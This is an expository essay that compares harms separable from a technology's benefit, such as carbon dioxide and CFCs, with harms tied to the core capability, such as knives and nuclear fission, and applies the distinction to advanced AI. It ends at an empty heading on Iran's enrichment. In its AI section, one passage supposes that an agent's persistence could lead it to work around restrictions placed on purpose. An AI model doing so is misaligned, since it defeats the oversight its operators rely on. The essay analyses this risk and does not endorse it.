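# By-product Harms and Harms Inseparable from a Technology's Core Capability: Carbon Emissions Compared with Advanced AI

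## When a harm can be removed and the benefit kept

Some technologies do harm through a by-product, which engineers can remove while keeping the benefit, and others do harm through the same property that makes them useful. The noise of a kitchen extractor fan is a by-product, and a manufacturer can reduce it by fitting larger blades that move the same amount of air while turning more slowly. A knife, however, cuts onions and fingers because it is sharp, so a cook who blunts it enough to make it safe can no longer use it to cut onions.

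Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is a by-product, like the noise of a fan. People want the energy, not the gas, and clean energy can replace fossil fuels. Engineering could remove the dangers of advanced AI if they are also by-products. But if they come from the same capability that makes AI useful, as a knife's danger comes from its sharp edge, people would have to restrict access, supervise use or use AI less.

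### Externalities, joint products and abatement

Economists have thought about unwanted effects mostly through the example of pollution. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou described cases in which a person serving a paying customer incidentally helps or harms other people, and nobody can collect payment for the help or compensation for the harm. Economists now call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Pigou's examples include the lighthouse, which guides ships that pay no toll, and factory smoke, which damages buildings and vegetables and raises the town's bills for laundry and artificial light.

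Calling a harm an externality means that it falls on people outside the transaction, whether or not anyone can remove it. Pigou's own examples differ on that point. A factory owner can spend money on preventing smoke and go on making the same goods, so a tax on smoke gives the owner a reason to prevent it. Pigou, following Bernard Shaw, also wanted to charge the trade in intoxicants for the extra police and prisons it makes necessary. But the intoxication that lands people in prison is also much of what the customer pays for, so a tax on drink works mainly by making people drink less.

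Smoke and factory goods are joint products, meaning that the same inputs produce both. *Bad Outputs* (Murty and Russell, 2017), a chapter on the economics of pollution, gives the example of a sheep, which yields milk, wool and mutton without the farmer having to divide it among them beforehand. Guns and butter, by contrast, compete for resources, so more of one means less of the other. Pollution is an unwanted joint product, although Baumgärtner points out in *Ambivalent joint production and the natural environment* that no substance is undesired in itself, so whether it is unwanted depends on circumstances.

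Abatement is any activity that reduces the harm. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide because coal contains sulphur. A power station can pass its exhaust through a scrubber, where lime or limestone turns part of the sulphur dioxide into gypsum. Dyckhoff (2023), in *Proper modelling of industrial production systems with unintended outputs*, notes that the price of gypsum can be positive or negative depending on the local market, so the station may be able to sell it or may have to pay someone to take it. Scrubbing also takes labour and equipment that could have gone into making electricity, so, as Murty and Russell observe, an unregulated plant that maximises its profit does no scrubbing.

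To test whether a harm can be separated from a benefit, we can hold the benefit fixed and find the lowest cost of reducing the harm by a given amount. If nearly all of the harm can be removed at a cost that still leaves the benefit worth having, the harm is a separable by-product. If, beyond some point, no amount of spending reduces the harm without also reducing the benefit, it is an entangled risk. Most cases will lie between these extremes, and the useful quantity is then the entangled share, φ, which is the share of a hazard that can be reduced only by reducing the capability or its use.

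The test holds the benefit fixed, so quieting a fan by running it at half speed doesn't count, because that also reduces ventilation. The test also uses the *lowest* cost of removing the harm, so finding one clumsy and expensive remedy proves little, since a better one may exist.

### Two models of a bad output

Production economics has two competing ways to describe a firm that produces something good and something bad together. The difference between them is close to the difference between a harm that is inseparable from a technology's core capability and one that is a by-product.

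The older approach goes back to Ronald Shephard's production theory of 1970, which Rolf Färe and co-authors later turned into a way of measuring the efficiency of polluting firms. Write *x* for the inputs, *y* for the good output, *z* for the bad one, and *T* for the set of all combinations that are technically possible. The central assumption, weak disposability, is:

If (x, y, z) ∈ T and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1, then (x, λy, λz) ∈ T.

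The approach assumes that a producer can always scale back the good and bad outputs together. A plant that makes 100 units of electricity and 80 of smoke could use the same inputs to make 50 of electricity and 40 of smoke. The approach does not guarantee in general that the plant could make 100 of electricity with only 40 of smoke. Its users normally also assume null-jointness, which means that zero smoke is possible only with zero electricity. Under both assumptions, with inputs held fixed, reducing the bad output generally means producing less of the good one.

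Førsund (2021), in *Performance measurement and joint production of intended and unintended outputs*, stresses that the formula allows proportional cuts in the two outputs but does not require them, though it is often read as if it did. The rate at which a firm gives up good output to reduce pollution may vary from one combination of outputs to another.

In *On modelling pollution-generating technologies*, Murty, Russell and Levkoff (2012) argued that no single relation of this sort can describe pollution correctly. One problem is that the older approach assumes a firm can always use more of any input, including coal, without changing anything else, which implies that a plant could burn unlimited coal without emitting more smoke. Null-jointness is also doubtful, because a plant with good enough abatement could in theory produce electricity with no net emissions.

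Their by-production model uses two relations in place of one. Let *c* be coal and *k* the inputs that cause no emissions, such as labour and machinery. A combination is possible when

f(c, k, y) ≤ 0 and z ≥ g(c).

The relation *f* describes the plant's engineering and limits how much electricity it can get from its coal, labour and machines. The relation *g* describes a natural process and sets the least pollution that a given amount of coal can cause. Electricity does not appear in *g*, so electricity and pollution rise together in this model, as they do in reality, only because both depend on coal.

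That absence is what makes separation possible. Suppose the plant adds a little machinery, a better boiler perhaps, and burns less coal, so that its output of electricity stays the same. Murty and Russell work out the effect on emissions, which in the present notation is

dz = −g′(c) × (marginal product of k ÷ marginal product of c) × dk.

The fraction is the coal that one more unit of machinery can replace, and *g*′(*c*) is the pollution that the last unit of coal causes. Suppose a unit of machinery replaces two tonnes of coal, each of which would have caused two and a half tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions fall by five tonnes, with no noticeable change for customers. If the machinery costs 300 and the coal would have cost 200, the change costs a net 100, or 20 per tonne of carbon dioxide. This calculation is the separability test in algebraic form, and repeating it for each further tonne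 gives an abatement cost curve.

Defenders of weak disposability answer part of this criticism by saying that their model includes abatement implicitly. A firm that diverts resources to cleaning up makes less of everything, so the good and the bad output fall together. On that reading, both camps agree that cleaning up takes resources, and they disagree about whether the model should show where those resources are used. Showing this is better for the present question, because if a model records only that smoke and electricity fall together, we cannot use it to distinguish a plant that needs a scrubber from a product that is harmful in itself.

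In its simple form, as Murty and Russell say, the by-production model does not apply when the output, rather than an input, causes the emission. For example, a dairy that makes a pungent cheese will produce the smell whatever machines it buys, so the emission *z* depends on the output *y*. The knife is a similar case, because the sharpness the cook paid for also injures the finger.

### Process, technology and service

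Whether a harm is separable also depends on how one describes the benefit. If the benefit is described as burning coal, the harm is inseparable because matter is conserved. The carbon in the fuel has to end up somewhere, and Førsund lists carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, tar and ash among the places it can go. Reducing the fire's oxygen supply only produces more carbon monoxide.

A coal-fired power station cannot avoid producing carbon dioxide, but it can capture some of the gas before it reaches the air, at a cost. Lighting a room does not require coal, since wind or sunlight can supply the electricity, so the carbon dioxide is separable from the lighting even though it is inseparable from burning coal.

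Whether a knife's danger can be removed also depends on how the service it provides is defined. If the service is sliced onions, a food processor that will not start until its lid is locked can provide them while keeping the blade away from fingers. But a cook who wants to cut whatever turns up, from bread to string to a chicken carcass, needs a sharp hand-held blade and still risks being cut.

People can make a harm look unavoidable by describing the benefit narrowly as a process, or removable by describing it as a service that leaves out the uses that are hard to replace. Dyckhoff makes the related point that the person building an industrial model chooses which inputs and outputs to distinguish, and that the choice depends on the model's purpose. The fairest rule is probably to describe the benefit as the people who want it would, and to count whatever a substitute fails to provide as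 a drawback. Under this rule, a food processor is an acceptable substitute for chopping onions, but its inability to handle chicken counts against it.

Dyckhoff separates rigid coupling, where the quantity of one output fixes the quantity of the other whatever the producer does with the inputs, from flexible coupling, where the producer can shift the balance between them within limits. There is a proof that the link is rigid in the relevant sense for carbon in coal, but for most harms there is only a record of attempts to separate them from the benefit. Twenty years of failure by well-funded engineers is decent evidence that a harm is inseparable in principle, while two years of failure by a few small groups shows mainly that nobody has separated it yet. Claims that a harm can be removed need the same caution, because a substitute that somebody expects to invent does not lower the harm today.

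### What the "service" is in the case of AI

A general-purpose AI model is one that can carry out many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions, whereas older systems did one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, such a model learns its abilities from very large amounts of data instead of having developers write them by hand. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called weights, whenever the model makes mistakes. An AI agent is a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight. It might run commands on a computer or edit files, working through many steps to produce a result somebody asked for.

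In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and picks up a great deal of knowledge in the process. In later stages, together called post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers, reward it for solving problems, and teach it to decline some requests.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that gains in a model's capability, meaning what it can do whether or not it is disposed or permitted to do it, increasingly come from post-training and not from pretraining alone. Developers therefore cannot count on post-training to make a model's conduct safe while leaving its capability unchanged. An earlier update in the same series, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, adds that the training techniques behind step-by-step reasoning and longer independent work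 create new difficulties with biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems.

Whether AI's danger can be separated from its benefit depends on what we count as the service, the equivalent of the lit room. If the service is intelligence in general, the ability to do whatever anyone asks, the danger is inseparable almost by definition, because someone may ask for something harmful. But the service could instead be the particular tasks people want done, such as repairing a program or summarising a contract. Hardly anyone who wants a contract summarised needs a system that could also design a pathogen, and a supplier might well provide the first ability without the second.

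The second description seems the better starting point because it is closer to what customers use, but it leaves out part of the appeal of a general-purpose model, which is that nobody has to list the tasks in advance. Some of the most valuable tasks, especially in research, are ones no one had thought of. A system confined to a list loses this benefit, and under the rule above, the loss counts as a drawback of making the system safe. The size of the loss depends on the danger in question.

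How much benefit is lost by removing a harm also depends on how the two are connected. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that the capabilities that make AI systems useful also create new risks. In their examples, a system that writes code may write malware, and one that summarizes scientific papers may help someone plan an attack. This identifies the source of the danger, but not how much usefulness would be lost by removing it. The two examples connect harm and benefit in different ways, and there are at least two other ways.

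Sometimes the benefit and the harm depend on the same knowledge. Facts about how a disease spreads are dual-use, meaning that they have both beneficial and harmful uses, such as developing vaccines and developing weapons. Such knowledge may at least be separable, so a developer could try to leave out the dangerous facts and keep the rest. Skills are harder to divide. A programmer who is good at finding software flaws can fix them or use them to break in, and there may be no separate fact to delete, only a general skill that improves with practice on harmless work.

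In other cases, the harmful act and the beneficial one are the same, and only the user differs. A locksmith opening a door for its owner uses the same tools and movements as a burglar. A safeguard therefore has to be based on who is asking and why, and it will sometimes block the owner.

An AI agent's pursuit of goals can cause harm even when no user intends it, and the harm comes from the same capability as the benefit. An agent is useful largely because it keeps going when its first attempt fails and finds another way to get the result. The persistence that helps it work around a missing file can also lead it to work around a restriction that someone put there on purpose.

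## Carbon dioxide from energy

Nobody can make a fossil fuel that burns without giving off carbon dioxide, because the carbon is the fuel. When carbon burns, each atom joins two atoms of oxygen:

C + O₂ → CO₂.

Carbon has an atomic weight of 12 and oxygen 16, so burning 12 tonnes of carbon produces 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Coal still burns well with less sulphur, which is an impurity, but it would hardly burn without its carbon. Natural gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal for the same heat because it is mostly methane, CH₄, and part of its heat comes from turning the hydrogen into water. A power company that switches from coal to gas can therefore reduce its emissions, but not to near zero.

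To supply electricity without emitting carbon dioxide, a company has to capture the gas at the chimney or switch to a source such as wind or sunlight. In a plant with capture, the exhaust passes through a liquid that absorbs the gas. The operator then heats the liquid to release the carbon dioxide, which it compresses and pumps underground. Some of the gas still escapes, and the process takes energy, so a coal plant with capture burns more coal to supply the same amount of electricity.

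The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated the savings from carbon capture, wind and solar power in *Cross-sectoral perspectives*, a chapter of its 2022 assessment. By 2030, carbon capture in the energy sector could cut emissions by about 0.5 billion tonnes a year, wind by 2.1 to 5.6 billion, and solar by 2 to 7 billion. Capture is also among the most expensive options in the sector, while most of the potential wind and solar power would cost no more than the fossil power it would replace.

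### How to build and read an abatement cost curve

A marginal abatement cost curve ranks ways of cutting emissions by their cost per tonne, from lowest to highest. For each option, an analyst estimates how many tonnes it could save in a year and divides its net cost by that number, as in the earlier example of the better boiler.

Large new solar plants had an average cost of $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024, 41% below the cheapest fossil alternative, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported by Argus Media (2025). This implies a cost of about $73 for the fossil plant. These are levelised costs, meaning the cost of building and running a plant over its life divided by the electricity it produces. If the fossil plant would have emitted 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which is about right for coal, the abatement cost is (43 − 73) ÷ 0.9, or about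 −$33 a tonne, so the buyer saves about $33 for each tonne of emissions avoided.

The analyst then draws each option as a block, with its width showing the tonnes it saves and its height showing its cost per tonne, and lines the blocks up from lowest to highest cost. Options that save money appear below the axis. We can estimate what a carbon tax of $50 a tonne might achieve by adding up the widths of the blocks below $50, since firms would rather pay for those options than pay the tax.

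The IPCC estimates that options costing $100 or less per tonne of emissions avoided could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions to half their 2019 level or lower by 2030. More than half of that reduction would cost under $20 a tonne. Together, the options could cut about 38 billion tonnes a year (range 32 to 44 billion) from projected emissions of about 60 billion. These figures include methane and other gases, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

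Most of the 38 billion tonnes of potential cuts on the IPCC's list would leave people with much the same goods and services as before. About 3 billion tonnes would come from eating less meat, living in smaller or fuller buildings, and travelling by bus or bicycle instead of by car. These cuts would not pass the test of holding the benefit fixed, because while some people would enjoy the changes, others would miss what they gave up.

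The blocks also affect each other. Insulating an electrically heated house saves less carbon once the grid runs on wind, so the IPCC counted only a quarter of the savings from lower electricity demand when it added up the sectors. The curve is least reliable at its expensive end, because few studies have looked at options costing between $100 and $200 a tonne. Those options determine whether anyone can remove the last tonnes.

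### The backstop price in the DICE model

For questions about the whole economy, economists often replace the blocks with a smooth formula. The best-known one belongs to DICE, a model by the American economist William Nordhaus that links economic growth, emissions, warming and the damage from warming. It gives the cost of abatement as a share of world output:

Λ = θ₁ × μ^θ₂.

The control rate μ is the share of emissions that policy removes, from 0 to 1. The parameter θ₁ is the cost of removing all emissions, and θ₂ sets how steeply the cost rises as μ increases. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) sets θ₁ at 0.109062 for 2020 and θ₂ at 2.6 in the 2023 version of the model.

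With those values, cutting emissions by half in 2020 would have cost 0.109 × 0.5^2.6, or 1.8% of output, while cutting them to zero would have cost 10.9%. The second half of the cuts would thus have cost about five times as much as the first. The last tenth alone would have cost 2.6% of output, more than the first half.

The value of θ₁ depends on the backstop price, which is the price per tonne at which a substitute removes the last tonne of emissions. The substitute might be solar or wind power, safe nuclear power or something that nobody has invented yet. To connect the two, write *Y* for output and σ for the emissions per dollar of output without any policy. Total abatement cost is then ΛY, and the tonnes removed are μσY. Dividing a small increase in the first by the matching increase in the second gives

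marginal cost per tonne = θ₁ × θ₂ × μ^(θ₂ − 1) ÷ σ.

When μ is 1, the marginal cost must equal the backstop price, *p*, so θ₁ = pσ ÷ θ₂ and the marginal cost at any other control rate is p × μ^1.6.

In the journal version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) use detailed energy models to put the backstop price at $515 a tonne in 2050, in 2019 dollars. They assume that it falls by 1% a year from 2020 to 2050, so it starts at about $696. Emissions in 2020, including gases other than industrial carbon dioxide, were about 0.407 tonnes per $1,000 of output. The formula gives 696 × 0.000407 ÷ 2.6 = 0.109, which agrees with their θ₁. It also reproduces their carbon prices. The policy they consider best on cost-benefit grounds removes 39% of emissions in 2050, for which the formula gives 515 × 0.39^1.6, or $114 a tonne, compared with the $115 they report.

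A finite backstop price means society can remove every tonne without giving up the energy, so DICE has an entangled share of zero built into it. If the source of a danger had no substitute, there would be no such price. The model is therefore not evidence that carbon is separable, though the energy models used to estimate the $515 price are some evidence. Barrage and Nordhaus expect the cost of zero emissions to fall from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% in 2100.

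The DICE prices are much higher than the IPCC's. The IPCC estimates that cutting 38 of 60 billion tonnes (63%) in 2030 would cost at most $100 a tonne, whereas the DICE formula puts the last tonne of a cut that size at about $300. Part of the gap is probably because the DICE formula starts at zero and so excludes options that save money. The IPCC also added up what each option could achieve, which is a more generous measure than estimating what a whole economy would do at a given price. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their backstop is expensive compared with some estimates for renewables and carbon capture.

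Separating carbon dioxide from energy takes time as well as money. It can be done over thirty years, but most of it cannot be done in five, because power stations, furnaces and lorries last for decades and people cannot replace them all at once. Barrage and Nordhaus found that holding warming to 1.5 °C would require emissions to drop almost to zero within five years. That would take either an implausible leap in abatement or a fall in output of around 75%.

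### Why clean energy became cheaper

In 2025, solar power cost $44 per megawatt-hour, onshore wind $33 and offshore wind $78, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026). Since 2010, costs have fallen by 89% for large solar plants, 71% for onshore wind and 63% for offshore wind, according to SolarQuarter's (2026) report on the same study. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports that the average price of battery packs, $108 per kilowatt-hour, is the lowest its survey has recorded. ESS News' *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall to $108/kWh* puts the drop since 2010 at 93%. Packs for storing power on the grid cost $70 per kilowatt-hour, 45% less than a year earlier.

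Deployment lowers these costs because solar panels, turbines and batteries are manufactured goods. As factories make more of them, engineers find ways to waste less material, production lines grow and suppliers compete for orders. Analysts measure this effect with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, three doublings cut the cost roughly in half. Coal power has less room for this because much of its cost comes from mining and transporting fuel. Solar manufacturing now happens on a very large scale. IRENA reports that the world installed more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, close to two-thirds of it in China.

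Early buyers create a beneficial externality. Someone who bought solar panels in 2010 paid a high price and helped to lower it for later buyers, which is an argument for subsidising early purchases. The effect is easy to overstate, because people also install more panels when panels are cheap. Prices can also fall without an equal fall in costs. BloombergNEF attributes part of the recent drop in battery prices to excess factory capacity and fierce competition, which may not last. Solar power got no cheaper in 2025, and IRENA expects slower declines from now on.

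Solar panels alone are a poor substitute for a coal plant because they produce nothing at night. In sunny regions in 2025, panels with enough batteries to supply electricity around the clock cost between $54 and $82 per megawatt-hour, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’*. Using those figures instead of $43 in the earlier calculation raises the abatement cost from −$33 a tonne to between −$21 and +$10. Solar power with batteries therefore costs about the same as coal power in these regions, but it costs more in regions with dark, still winters.

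### Temporary subsidies and permanent ones

If clean energy gets cheaper as people use it, a government might be able to subsidise it for a while and then stop. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out when this is possible. In their model the economy makes its output *Y* from a clean input, *C*, and a dirty one, *D*:

Y = (C^((ε−1)/ε) + D^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1)).

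Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between the clean and dirty inputs. If ε is 3 and the clean input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty use rises by about 3%. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Buyers who want more of one complement also want more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

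Scientists in the model work on whichever kind of technology will earn them more, and each invention builds on earlier ones of the same kind. When clean and fossil-fuel inputs are substitutes, research is more profitable in the sector that is already ahead. Fossil fuels start ahead, so without policy they attract all the research, and pollution grows until the environment collapses. A subsidy for clean research can draw scientists to clean technology. Once that technology has a big enough lead, they stay with it for their own profit, and the government can end the subsidy.

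Whether pollution then stops growing depends on whether ε, which measures how easily the clean input can replace the dirty one, is at least 1/(1 − α), where α measures the importance of machines in production. If α is one third, the threshold is 1.5. After research has switched to clean technology, the use of the dirty input changes in proportion to the level of clean technology raised to the power α + (1 − α)(1 − ε). With ε at 3, that power is −1, so each doubling of clean technology eventually halves the use of the dirty input. With ε at 1.2, the power is +0.2, and each doubling raises dirty use by about 15%. This happens because better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, and a richer economy uses more of the dirty input unless the clean one can replace it easily enough. If it can't, policy has to be permanent. If the inputs are complements, growth always requires more of the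 dirty one, and the only way to prevent disaster is to stop growing.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider the first case the most realistic for energy, provided people can store and transport renewable power efficiently. Even then, they advise against delay, because dirty technology moves further ahead in the meantime. Clean technology then takes longer to catch up, and growth is slow for longer. The best policy in their model combines a carbon tax, which reduces pollution now, with a research subsidy, which changes what inventors work on.

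In another version of the model, research can make existing machines cleaner but cannot replace them. The subsidies then have to be permanent, and they slow growth because scientists working on pollution are not raising productivity. Carbon capture at the chimney looks like a real example. However good it gets, it adds to a coal plant's costs, so the owner has no reason to run it once the subsidy or tax ends, whereas a wind farm that produces cheaper electricity than coal needs no such support.

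The elasticity may not stay constant as clean energy expands. Wiskich (2019) examines what happens if it falls as the clean share rises, since intermittent power becomes harder to fit into the grid. Solar power can readily replace coal at noon in summer, but replacing the last of the coal means supplying power on winter evenings. *Firm Heterogeneity, Industry Dynamics and Climate Policy* (Jo and Karydas, 2024) describes an effect in the opposite direction. Firms differ in how easily they can change fuels, and climate policy drives the least flexible out of business, which raises the average elasticity and substantially lowers the carbon tax needed. Cheap batteries also help keep the elasticity high, but the last fifth of fossil power may well be harder to replace than the first.

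### Cement and aviation

Cement is harder than electricity because much of its carbon dioxide does not come from the fuel. Cement makers heat limestone to get lime:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂.

Heating 100 tonnes of pure limestone produces 56 tonnes of lime and 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, even in a kiln powered entirely by solar energy. In Murty and Russell's terms, this emission depends on the product. Builders can reduce it by replacing some of the lime in cement with other materials, which the IPCC estimates could cut emissions by about 0.28 billion tonnes a year by 2030. They can also use more wood, for example in house frames, but wood can't replace cement in a dam. The obvious remedy for the remaining emissions is to capture carbon dioxide at the chimney, which catches the gas from both the limestone and the fuel.

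Batteries are heavy for the energy they hold, which limits their use in aircraft. A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 12 kilowatt-hours and a kilogram of good battery about 0.3. Electric motors waste less energy than jet engines, but not by enough to make up the difference. The IPCC sees a niche for electric aircraft on short trips, with biofuels, hydrogen and synthetic fuels for longer ones. Biofuels and synthetic fuels still give off carbon dioxide when they burn, but they help because plants or a chemical works took that carbon out of the air beforehand.

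An airline could also keep burning kerosene and pay someone to remove the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so the removal can happen anywhere. The IPCC gives a cost of $100 to $300 a tonne for machines that do this and store the gas underground. A litre of jet fuel produces about 2.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so removal would add roughly 25 to 75 cents to its price. Flying would become noticeably more expensive, but people could still fly. On these figures, aviation's carbon dioxide is an expensive by-product rather than an entangled risk. However, the figures are projections, and companies have built very few of these machines. The IPCC still considers some removal unavoidable for reaching net zero, because farming, shipping and heavy industry will also have emissions left over.

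### CFCs and their replacements

Refrigerators and aerosol cans used to contain chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Chemists chose them because they react with almost nothing, so they neither burn nor poison anyone and are safe to have in a kitchen. The same stability made them harmful, because it let them last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

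However, other chemicals could also keep food cold, which was what people wanted. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production and later to end it. Manufacturers moved first to HCFCs, which contain hydrogen and mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, and then to HFCs, which contain no chlorine.

These substitutes protected the ozone layer better but still warmed the climate. Over a century, a kilogram of the HFC that became standard in car air conditioning traps well over a thousand times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced traps several times more, so the switch helped the climate too. But demand for cooling kept growing, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to phase down HFCs as well. This second replacement also looks cheap. The IPCC estimates that cutting fluorinated gases, most of which are HFCs, could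 avoid emissions equivalent to about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030, with around three-quarters of the reduction costing less than $20 a tonne.

Many of the newest refrigerants have a weak molecular bond, so they break down in the air within days and cause little warming. The same weak bond makes some of them slightly flammable. Some of the safety of CFCs depended on the stability that made them harmful, and engineers now have to provide that safety by putting less gas in each machine and keeping it away from sparks.

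## Nuclear fission

Nuclear reactors and atomic bombs release energy in the same way. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction steady, so that each split leads on average to one more. In a bomb, the number of splits multiplies until the material blows itself apart. Carbon dioxide is a by-product of burning coal for energy, whereas the danger of a bomb is the energy itself, released in a tiny fraction of a second.

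### Enrichment and plutonium

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, and 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90%.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes at the beginning. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), an infographic from the American non-profit organisation NTI, starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. An enrichment plant has to remove 860 of the others to reach 5%, another 105 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach about 90%. NTI puts these three stages at 70%, 20% and 10% of the total effort. A country that has made power-station fuel has therefore done more than two-thirds of the work needed to make that uranium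 weapons-grade. It can also use the same machines for the rest, which is why the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) says the line between civil and military enrichment is hard to distinguish.

Power-station fuel would still need more enrichment to work as an explosive. The lower the enrichment, the more uranium a chain reaction needs, and at 5% the amount is far too large for a weapon. The official threshold between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is 20%. The US Atomic Energy Commission introduced it in 1954, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, later adopted it.

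The other way to get material for a bomb is from a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also be used in a reactor or a bomb. The plutonium stays mixed into intensely radioactive spent fuel until someone extracts it, a step called reprocessing. France does this on a large scale to make new reactor fuel. A country that buys its fuel abroad and has no reprocessing plant can run power stations for decades without having either bomb material in usable form.

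### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, a US government committee under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, appointed five consultants to study how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the laboratory that built the bomb. The group wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It concluded that developing atomic energy for peace and developing it for bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

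The consultants argued that if governments only promised not to build bombs, each could rely only on the others' good faith, and fear that the others were cheating would tempt all of them to cheat. They had first hoped that inspectors could solve this problem, but changed their minds. Guarding a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and accounts. Few able scientists would want such dreary work, and inspectors would struggle to recognise a new kind of factory if they had never heard of the process it used.

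The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority should own or lease the world's uranium deposits and run every dangerous step itself. This was conceivable because atomic energy requires uranium. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out, control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Nations and companies would keep activities that could not contribute to a bomb, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, with an added isotope that makes it hard to use in weapons.

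Denatured fuel was the plan's closest equivalent to a clean substitute, and some of the public thought it was a complete solution. In April 1946, the Department of State published a correction by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that a country would probably need one to three years to build a plant that could remove the added isotope and to process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But if the country might already have a secret plant, nobody should count on even one year of warning.

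The safe power stations also depended on dangerous reactors for their fuel. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that dangerous reactors making this fuel would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor. Any one country could therefore separate the benefit from the danger by leaving the dangerous work to the authority, but the world as a whole could not. Similarly, a country today can buy enriched fuel without having an enrichment plant, but somebody still has to enrich the uranium.

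President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no great power could veto, and the Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected the plan.

### Treaty and inspection

President Eisenhower took nearly the opposite approach in his Atoms for Peace speech of 1953. The United States would share civil nuclear technology with other countries, and they would promise to use it peacefully. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was to promote the technology and check that countries kept their promises. The policy gave many countries research reactors and trained scientists, but it also spread the means of making bombs. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

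Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. It therefore relies on inspectors to watch dangerous plants under national control, an arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had thought hopeless.

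The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty is not the only reason the number is low, since many governments had allies to protect them or found the bomb too expensive.

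IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, put seals and cameras on stored material, and take samples. They cannot stop a government from making a bomb, but they can raise the chance that others find out in time to react. They can also miss things, as they did in Iraq, whose secret weapons programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but countries are free not to sign it.

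The IAEA's inspection work cost roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. Spread over the world's nuclear electricity, that is about six euro cents per megawatt-hour, a tiny fraction of the price of power. A few hundred inspectors cover the whole world, about as many as consultants in 1946 wanted for one plant.

The United States also uses its nuclear exports to keep other countries from making their own fuel. It has 26 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 51 governments, according to The New Republic. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up making fuel, according to The Week's *The US-Saudi Arabia nuclear agreement* (2026). CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* reports that the country now gets 25% of its electricity from nuclear power. It therefore kept the benefit of nuclear power without the most dangerous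 plants, which are those that make fuel.

The July 2026 agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia sets out what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a possible path to uranium enrichment on Saudi soil, contrary to long-standing American policy. FPRI's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) argues that the concessions undermine decades of work against the spread of nuclear weapons and may bring American industry little in return. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, takes a more favourable view. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to come into force in December 2026.

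### Iran's enrichment

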